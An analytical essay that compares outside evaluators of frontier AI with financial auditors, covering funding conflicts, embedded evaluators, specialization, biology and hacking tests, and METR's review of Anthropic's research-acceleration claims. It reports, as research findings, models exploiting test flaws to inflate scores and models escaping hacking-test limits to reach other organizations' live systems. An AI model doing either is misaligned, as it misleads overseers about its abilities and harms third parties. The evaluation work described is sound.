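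Limits on income from individual clients can also miss an auditor's dependence on a whole industry. An auditor with eleven equal clients, all AI developers, would satisfy the 10% rule but still get all its income from one industry. It might hesitate to publish something that embarrassed all of them. A limit on total income from AI developers, like FAR.AI's 10%, deals with this. Gujarat's auditors show that spreading income across clients may still not be enough. A team there with 15 equal clients would have drawn only 6.7% of its fees from each.

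A limit on fees from developers would miss donations from their employees. In 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit AI evaluator, received no money directly from developers, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, in unrestricted personal donations. If much of the donors' wealth is in company shares, a damaging report could leave them with less to give. Transluce refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control, and bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it.

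A limit on fees would also not cover free access to models. Gyges objects that the access METR accepts from AI companies is worth a lot of money, so refusing their cash doesn't make METR financially independent.

An evaluator can also have ties to a developer's competitor. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the AI research company Goodfire would be one of its evaluators. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, so Goodfire could be tempted to judge OpenAI too harshly. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. A common fund that paid every evaluator would stop a developer from using the fee as a threat, but it wouldn't remove conflicts of this kind.

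### Should evaluators work inside AI companies?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much closer relationship in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. These "embedded evaluators" would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not other companies followed.

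The case for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that outsiders see too little of what happens there and learn of problems too late. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that Anthropic still chooses what to put in its own safety reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who test only the final version of a model miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which an evaluator can't observe by questioning a model. Apollo has been preparing to do embedded evaluations itself, so it would benefit if the idea spread.

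EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices.

Critics think that giving evaluators a badge and a desk at the company they check invites capture through familiarity. In Krywko's article, Chiodo predicts that these evaluators will go to staff drinks on Fridays and end up reluctant to criticize people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can withdraw METR's access.

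Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The precedent is not very reassuring. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by Columbia finance professor David Beim, found that supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had been slow to make the bank fix them, even though they had legal powers that METR lacks.

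Amodei's main protection against capture is the evaluators' right to publish. According to Krywko, Anthropic may remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Chiodo thinks the right to redact is a fatal weakness, and Edwards expects Anthropic to redact on political and commercial grounds.

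These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact the whole review, though Anthropic did neither. Under the new terms, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on the removed material.

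In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, which is a problem if they suspect that METR is too close to Anthropic.

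The right to publish also protects only evaluators who want to publish something critical, and those who have gradually come to share the company's view of what is normal may not. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation. A law could stop a company from withdrawing access after a bad report, but evaluators could still become friends with the company's staff. Evaluation groups could limit this by assigning staff to a different company every year or two, or by having colleagues who never work in the developer's offices write the conclusions. Both would be difficult for a small specialist group, which may have only a few people able to do the work.

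## How do AI evaluators divide the work today, and does accounting's evidence apply to them?

Most private AI evaluators focus on one kind of risk or one way of testing. Accounting's evidence is mostly about auditors who know their client's industry, and nearly all private AI evaluators already know the AI industry well. The evidence can therefore help a developer choose between an experienced AI evaluator and a firm that has never tested a model, but it is much less useful for choosing between a biologist and a generalist who both know AI.

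### Who tests what?

OpenAI used at least five outside testers for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested what the model knew about biology and which biological tasks it could carry out by itself. Irregular, a security company, tested the model's hacking ability. Gray Swan tested whether attackers could take control of the model by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a web page (prompt injection). Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed the model's alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. UK AISI separately assessed how well people could monitor the model's reasoning.

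Anthropic had METR test how far Claude Fable 5.1 could automate AI research, and METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that this risk was low. METR also does work closer to auditing. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and, as Brundage and colleagues note, has used OpenAI's private statements about future models to judge the risks of a current one.

Transluce specializes in a method instead of a risk, emphasizing evaluations that examine what happens inside a model. Government institutes tend to choose risks that match their national priorities and security expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

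These organizations are all small compared with the developers. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Apollo had about 15 to 20 employees. UK AISI had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

Evaluators also differ in how much of a model they can see. Most can only question a model and read its answers, as any customer can. A few also see its reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working out an answer. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo these traces since GPT-5, according to its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Hardly any outsiders can examine the inner workings of an unreleased model, which is a problem for groups like Transluce that study those workings.

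| Organization | Risk domains | Type of work | Access | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy, automated AI research, sabotage | Tests of models, reviews of risk reports | Unreleased models, reasoning traces, some internal records | Donations, none from AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Deception and other misalignment | Tests of models | Unreleased models, reasoning traces | OpenAI offers payment |
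| SecureBio | Biology | Tests of models and safeguards | Unreleased models, with and without safeguards | Nonprofit; OpenAI offers payment |
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | Tests of models | Unreleased models, some with fewer safeguards | Commercial; OpenAI offers payment |
| Transluce | Several | Study of models' inner workings | Varies by developer | Donations, many from AI companies' staff |
| UK AISI | Several, including cybersecurity, biology and alignment | Tests of models and safeguards | Unreleased models, sometimes reasoning traces | UK government |
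| CAISI | Mainly national-security risks | Tests of models | Unreleased models | US government |
| Schellman, A-LIGN | Mainly information security | Checks of controls | Company records and staff | Client fees |

The funding column is vague for three evaluators because OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors but doesn't list which ones decline.

Large accounting firms appear to have played little part in testing frontier models so far. Schellman and A-LIGN, which mostly assess companies' security and compliance, are closer to accounting's tradition. (A-LIGN's Patrick Sullivan wrote the Federal News Network commentary warning that careless auditors could undercut careful ones.) Some leading developers already hire auditors for SOC 2 reports, which examine a company's security controls under American accountants' standards. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of work mature, but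 they find much less outside scrutiny of security problems specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights.

### Why do developers hire outsiders?

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, gives three reasons for using outside assessors. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can examine a safety claim using methods the developer didn't choose, such as trying to break its safeguards. They can also supply skills or staff the developer lacks.

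These jobs require different mixes of knowledge. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, finds that its new model falls just short of the hacking ability its safety policy treats as dangerous. To rerun the tests, an outsider mainly needs to be good at testing AI, although the Frontier Model Forum recommends expertise in the subject as well. To judge whether the tests measured real hacking or only puzzle-solving, the outsider must know how real attacks work. If nobody at Larkfield can write a realistic test, the company needs an experienced hacker, who could work with its AI engineers.

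A generalist could do some of the confirming. The Forum wants reviewers to look for common mistakes in reasoning, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety, or citing only favorable results. A careful reader can catch these in any field. But the Forum also expects reviewers to know the risk in question, and suggests that independent testing becomes more useful as a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. If so, developers will need more specialists as their models improve.

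Practical limits have affected how OpenAI uses outside evaluators. For GPT-5, it invited outside groups to apply their own methods to biology, hacking, deception and long unsupervised tasks. Anyone can download and retrain another of its models, gpt-oss, so OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Few outsiders had the computers or expertise to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

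OpenAI has also used subject experts who may know little about testing AI. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it gave a panel of experts a version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful one. The experts tested it on biological scenarios of their own and rated how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI designed the exercise and the questionnaire, so the experts only had to contribute their knowledge of biology.

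In most of these cases, the developer starts with a question about a particular danger and looks for someone who can help answer it. It probably knows that it has too few virologists. It is less likely to notice that its managers ignore bad news, or to want to pay someone to find out. The Forum's report deliberately leaves out broader auditing. The number of specialists today therefore reflects what developers have wanted to buy, and is weak evidence that specializing protects the public best.

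### Nearly every AI evaluator is already an industry specialist

All frontier AI developers belong to one industry, so an evaluator that works only for them is a specialist in the sense used in accounting, regardless of how many risks it tests.

Market share, accounting's usual measure of specialization, can't distinguish between these evaluators. A listed company normally has one auditor at a time, so the auditors' shares of an industry add up to 100%. But OpenAI used at least five outside testers on a single model. If the same five also tested every other leading developer's models, each would have a market share of 100%. SecureBio, which employs virologists, would then have the same market share as Irregular, which employs hackers.

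The idea behind the measure is still useful, because AI evaluators have their own kind of industry knowledge. Much of it concerns elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out the most a model can do in a test. OpenAI cites a hacking test in which UK AISI let models write up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit, so a tester who had stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the danger.

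Tests can also make a model look too capable. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that the model had obtained by exploiting flaws in the tests. In one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target. Some early versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred from the name of a setting in the test's software that there was only one right answer. A biologist checking the biology could easily have missed this.

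These problems arise in biology, hacking and most other subjects, so what an evaluator learns about them in one field should help in the next. Like the hospital auditor reviewing a bank's file, a virologist who has never tested a model has expertise but may not know what a normal result looks like. The planted-error experiments suggest that such people miss many errors. This part of accounting's evidence transfers best, and it favors hiring evaluators with AI experience over accountants or scientists without any, at least for tests of models.

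The advantage is probably smaller for checks of governance. Comparing the dates on Larkfield's release forms with the dates its models went on sale is much the same task as a similar check at a bank. Thibodeau's experiment, in which practice at reviewing loans helped auditors in an unfamiliar industry, is a better guide here. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, agrees with Desai that neither technical testers nor assurance professionals can do the whole job.

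### A biologist is more like an actuary

When a company owes its workers pensions, its auditor may call in an actuary to check how long the workers are likely to live. Accounting researchers wouldn't call the actuary an industry specialist, because the same person might do this work for an airline one week and a supermarket the next. Tax experts and property appraisers play a similar role in audits.

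An expert in biological risk is more like the actuary than like a banking auditor, because the expert answers a difficult question that could come up at a drug maker as well as an AI company. Studies that compare industry specialists with other auditors don't address whether this kind of expert is worth having. The two studies that Hoitash describes, on auditors with expertise in particular complex transactions, are more relevant. They favor depth, but two studies of financial transactions are weak evidence about experts in biological risk.

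In accounting, an auditor may use an actuary's work but is responsible for the whole audit. AI developers have been hiring specialists, the equivalent of actuaries and tax experts, but have not yet hired an auditor to take on that wider responsibility. For example, SecureBio delivered its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, to OpenAI, and no outside auditor appears to have been responsible for combining it with other testers' findings.

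### How would anyone know that an evaluator was wrong?

AI has only scattered equivalents of accounting's restatements. OpenAI keeps a change log for its GPT-6 Astra card, and 19 days after publishing the card it corrected some health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. But OpenAI had made these measurements itself and chose to correct them. No comparable record shows which faults outside evaluators have missed.

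This weakens the argument that specialists will be careful in order to protect their reputations. Clients can't punish an evaluator for a mistake that no one discovers, and they may struggle to recognize a good evaluator. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." A group could become known as the leading specialist in some risk without anyone having checked its accuracy.

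The lack of feedback may also limit what specialists learn from experience. A bank auditor who accepts an estimate of bad loans finds out within a few years how many borrowers stopped paying. An evaluator who concludes that a model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon will probably never learn whether that was right. In cybersecurity, a tester can run an attack and see if it works. Specialized practice should therefore improve judgment more in cybersecurity than in biological weapons or loss of control, where nobody can safely test the worst cases.

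Kowaleski's method of counting what auditors corrected suggests a partial substitute for restatements. One such correction came before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio tested an early variant with its automatic biology filters switched off and found that it refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all such requests under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every one, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). (Variants with the full safeguards had refused them all along.)

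If evaluators always published corrections like this one, researchers could compare how many corrections specialists and generalists prompt, after adjusting for differences between the models. A developer could also plant faults in a model and see which evaluators find them. That test would be the closest to accounting's experiments.

### Few clients, but many models

Specialists usually need a large market. An auditor who specializes in supermarkets needs enough supermarkets to audit. Only about half a dozen companies develop leading AI models in the United States, which seems too few to support a separate group of evaluators for each risk.

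However, each company releases many models. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later, on 17 November. At that rate, it would release about five major models a year. If six developers did the same and all used one biology evaluator, that evaluator would have to test about 30 models a year.

A rough calculation shows why scarce experts might work for several developers. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, so suppose that a test takes three weeks and, as a guess, a team of two virologists. Thirty tests a year, five for each of the six developers, would take 90 weeks of team time. Two teams working 45 weeks a year could do them all with four virologists. If each developer had its own evaluator with its own team, they would need 12 virologists, and each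 team would have no biology testing to do for two-thirds of its working year.

Releases don't arrive evenly. If four developers finished a model in the same month, two teams couldn't keep up, and at least one developer would have to wait or accept a hurried test. But the Frontier Model Forum says that people who combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in a field like biology are rare, so keeping spare teams idle between releases would waste scarce expertise.

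The small number of clients therefore strengthens the case for individual experts who specialize by risk and are shared among developers. But it doesn't settle where they should work, because a single broad evaluator serving all six developers could employ the same four virologists and keep them just as busy. Groups that work only on AI would still depend on very few clients.

Developers seem more willing to share evaluators than Coca-Cola and PepsiCo were to share an auditor. Irregular has tested models for OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Irregular is also an evaluation partner of Anthropic. This may be partly because testers learn less about a company than auditors do. A hacker who tests a finished model doesn't need to see the developer's research plans. Rivals might object more to sharing an auditor who attends management meetings and reads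 internal records, which would make it harder for one broad auditor to serve them all.

### Without agreed standards, evaluators have to decide what counts as dangerous

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting rules, but AI evaluators often have to agree on the criteria with each client. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom, "A hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good."

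Developers don't report the same tests in the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' safety reports with STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 for its best-reported test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19 for its best-reported test. Developers also used different variations of SecureBio's virology test, so comparing their scores could have misled readers.

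Specialists gain in the short run if no rule defines how much help with a virus is too much. Somebody then has to judge which steps would stop a novice and whether the model's advice would get the novice past them. A generalist who doesn't know biology can't do that well.

Accounting offers weak evidence against specializing. Dowling and Moroney found that specializing helped auditors more in a regulated industry, and AI has had few detailed rules for a specialist to master. But AI specialists are valuable mainly because they know the science, so I doubt that this finding applies to them.

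The specialists' advantage may shrink as standards improve. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard written by a group that included staff of METR and SecureBio. Once experts have listed what a good report must contain, a generalist can check much of a report against that list, though judging the quality of the test would still take a biologist.

The lack of standards also hurts broad audits. Brundage and colleagues note that developers' safety claims have often been too vague for outsiders to verify. An auditor can check whether Larkfield's head of safety signed a form, but would have trouble checking a promise to keep risks "acceptable". For now, a specialist who can measure something definite has an easier job than a generalist who has to judge a whole company against vague promises.

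### How long does an evaluator's expertise last?

Experience builds up slowly in accounting, and the study of Spanish audit partners treated even old audits as useful experience. AI evaluators can't rely on old experience in the same way, because their work has changed. A few years ago, they typically asked a model a question and judged its answer. Now they often have to give it tools, let it work through many steps and check whether it cheated.

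Their tests go out of date even faster. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two hacking tests because recent models had reached the top of the scale. It still used ExploitBench, a public test, but the model scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects this score is partly inflated because the model remembered some old software flaws from its training. OpenAI also replaced two biology tests and is considering retiring others. SecureBio has had to write a second version of its virology test that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts.

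The underlying science changes more slowly than the methods for testing AI models. A virologist's knowledge of how to grow a virus in a laboratory should still be useful in ten years, while a method for getting the best performance out of this year's models may be outdated by next year. A firm that audits one AI company a year would probably fall behind, so rapid change strengthens the case for evaluators who work on AI full-time.

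Rapid change also favors dividing the work by risk. Suppose tests in each of four risk domains last a year. A biology group has to write one new set every year, while a group that covers all four domains has to write four. Without experts in all four fields, the broad group will end up running old tests that no longer show anything. But a group whose reputation depends on one famous test can lose its specialty when models start to get full marks on it.

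AI evaluators also face a danger that financial auditors don't, because a model can act on its own during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found models going beyond the intended limits of hacking tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organizations' live systems. The Next Web reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had left the test systems connected to the internet.

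Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but a single incident could do serious damage. Irregular specializes in security, so expertise in the risk being tested didn't prevent the mistake. A biology laboratory with little experience of containing AI agents might find containment even harder. This is a reason for a dozen small specialist groups not to build separate test environments. They could run their tests on shared, well-protected systems and leave containment to people who do it full-time.

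## What does domain expertise add to dangerous-capability tests?

Domain experts contribute most at the beginning of a dangerous-capability test, when someone has to work out how a model could help cause harm, and at the end, when someone has to decide whether the model's score is worrying. In between, knowing how to get good work out of an AI model often matters more. Experts can also be badly wrong. Before the largest public laboratory trial of AI help for novices, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that AI users would succeed about five times as often as they did.

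### From a threat to a score

Testers begin by describing who might want to cause harm, what they would have to do, and which steps they can't manage today. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (published before February 2025) explains that without this description, nobody can translate a test result into an estimate of risk. A general tester might start by asking whether a model knows a lot about dangerous viruses. A virologist would know that much of this information is in textbooks, and that people who own the textbooks still fail at some steps, which are the ones worth testing.

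Testers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that call for similar skills. An expert has to judge whether those tasks are hard for the same reasons as making the weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a bioweapons test that may measure only general knowledge of microbiology. Harmless models will pass tasks that are too easy, so the result gives no useful warning. If the tasks are too hard, a model that could help a novice with something simpler will fail and look safe.

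General testers often have the advantage in elicitation. In UK AISI's hacking tests, results improved by up to 59% when models could write ten times as much, which shows how much depends on the setup. A biologist can still help by noticing when an answer is wrong in only one detail, which a follow-up question might fix.

But an expert tester can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in a novice's hands, because the expert knows what to ask. To assess the threat from novices, UK AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. A model's responses may also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models responded more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee.

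Testers also need a human comparison to interpret a score. A model's 40% on a set of virology questions could be alarming or trivial, depending on how well people do on them. Testers have to decide whether to compare the model with experts or novices, how much time to give the people, and whether to let them use the internet. A virologist can tell whether the comparison is fair. For example, plant virologists may do badly on questions about human viruses, so a model that outscores them hasn't necessarily outscored the relevant experts.

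Finally, interpreting the score takes domain expertise. Suppose Larkfield's model writes ten laboratory plans, each with one mistake. The plans may be dangerous if a beginner would notice and correct the mistakes, but nearly useless if each mistake would ruin weeks of work without leaving any clue to the cause. A general tester counting mistakes would give the plans the same score in both cases.

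Expert time is scarce, so UK AISI planned to start with quick automated tests and move to slower ones if the results were worrying. It would reserve full expert probing and trials with human participants for the most serious cases. This saves weeks of work when a model is plainly weak. However, if the automated test makes a dangerous model look harmless, the experts never examine it. UK AISI said it was an open question how often this happens.

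### What happened when novices tried the work in a laboratory?

By mid-2025, leading models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting. This suggested that a chatbot could give a novice something close to expert help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory.

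The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Before the random assignment, everyone received safety training and four hours of practice with AI. Participants then worked alone and were told what to achieve but not how to do it.

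The five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Share finishing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
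|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Only nine people finished, so the comparison is very uncertain. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They put the chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, at 73%.

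Other measures somewhat favored the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical model that combined the tasks, the estimated benefit was about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

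The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and registering the trial in advance would have made it hard to change the main measure without anyone noticing.

### Why did written tests and the laboratory disagree?

A biologist would want to know where people got stuck, because the headline figures alone could suggest that AI doesn't help or that the written tests were worthless. When growing cells, participants could get useful step-by-step instructions from the models. Assembling DNA was harder because they had to pick exactly the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones, a mistake that careful lab work can't fix. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group but was about equally likely to request the right ones.

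The written tests also assume an expert user. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert can spot a doubtful answer and ask again, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the gap, and another is that participants didn't know how to use the models effectively. There is some evidence against the second explanation, since people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it.

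Laboratory knowledge is also necessary to see what the trial left out. The work was easier than it would be for someone acting alone, because participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and participants who had got further by the end might have finished with more time.

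Yet the experts misjudged the tasks in both directions. Growing cells was easier for beginners than the researchers had expected, although it supposedly depends on skills learned from a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expert advice and a pilot had suggested. Someone who mastered a technique 20 years ago may not remember what it was like to be a beginner. Hiring a better virologist won't fix this, but an evaluator can watch beginners attempt the tasks to see which ones they find hard.

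The trial also doesn't give a reliable estimate for current models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. It is better evidence that a model's written score can be a poor guide to the practical help it gives than that the mismatch is still as large.

### What does a perfect hacking score mean?

Cybersecurity testers can test the real skill more safely than biologists can, but they still need expertise to interpret the results. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench in September 2026, OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the software flaws during training. A general tester could check for this by comparing the dates of the flaws with those of the training data. A security expert could also write programs with flaws that no model has seen.

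A domain expert would ask what part of an attack a test score covers. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between types of hacking task, so a score on one type is a poor guide to performance on the others.

Suppose an attack has four steps and a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If it gets one try per step, its chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If it gets up to four tries per step, and the tries are independent, its chance at each step rises to about 94% and its chance of completing the attack rises to about 77%. Judging whether an attacker could keep trying unnoticed requires knowledge of how real networks work, so two testers could reach very different conclusions from the same scores.

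### Did METR catch a misstatement at Anthropic?

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is probably the closest thing in AI to an auditor catching a misstatement. It concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research, which matters because models that help build better models could improve faster than people can check them.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of this project.) In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

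METR read a private version of the same report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

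METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A similar case in accounting would be a company that tells investors its debts are below the limit in its loan agreement, while acknowledging in private papers that they may be above it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 would normally be immaterial, but here it could affect whether the company has passed its own limit. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out the doubt, so it was closer to a misleading omission than to a false figure.

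METR also made its own estimate for October, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them.

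The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic could therefore still argue that AI hadn't doubled the speed of its research, although the threshold Cotra describes counts overall progress.

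These figures are too uncertain, and came too late, to prove that the August report was wrong. Anthropic's own private version contains stronger evidence that it was. The METR employee who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work.

### Was it METR's expertise or its access?

METR could make the discovery only because it had access to both the public and the private wording. Internal data also changed the picture of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability jumped once and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Unreleased models make that argument much harder to sustain. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. They were already experts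 in the subject, but without the internal data they had apparently reached the wrong answer.

Brinsa reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff credited the company's best internal model with speeding up their own work about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing power. A less specialized team might have trusted the polls and reported a far larger speedup.

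METR had shown the same kind of judgment with less access. Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the survey's small sample and wording, and drew on its own earlier research into how badly people judge how much AI speeds them up. METR saw some private evidence for that review, but it could have made much of this criticism from the published report.

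So the two findings from the autumn probably needed different skills. A careful accountant with both versions of the August report could have noticed that one expressed more doubt than the other, since comparing a company's public claims with its private records is ordinary audit work. The accountant would have had much more trouble estimating the pace of research or deciding which indicator in the private report mattered. To measure the value of METR's expertise directly, Anthropic would have to give the same records to a competent team that doesn't specialize in AI research, and it doesn't seem to have done this.

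Even METR, an expert team with unusual access, depended on what Anthropic chose to provide. It worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Two months earlier, for a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It added a few of its own tests over ten working days.

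AI specialists may also need other experts more than this case suggests. METR was studying AI research, so its knowledge of AI was also domain knowledge. In biology, AI expertise and domain expertise are separate skills, and few people have both.

### Does an audit team need to match the developer's team?

Maurice Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the team it audits role for role, because nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart on the audit team. He also told Krywko that access to a million documents is as useless to auditors as access to none, because they mainly need access to people.

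The argument for domain expertise is strongest when an auditor has to question an explanation. Suppose a Larkfield engineer says that a suspicious drop in a model's hacking score came from a harmless change in its training data. An auditor who has never prepared such data can't tell whether that explanation makes sense. Someone who has done the job might ask why the model's scores for ordinary programming didn't fall too.

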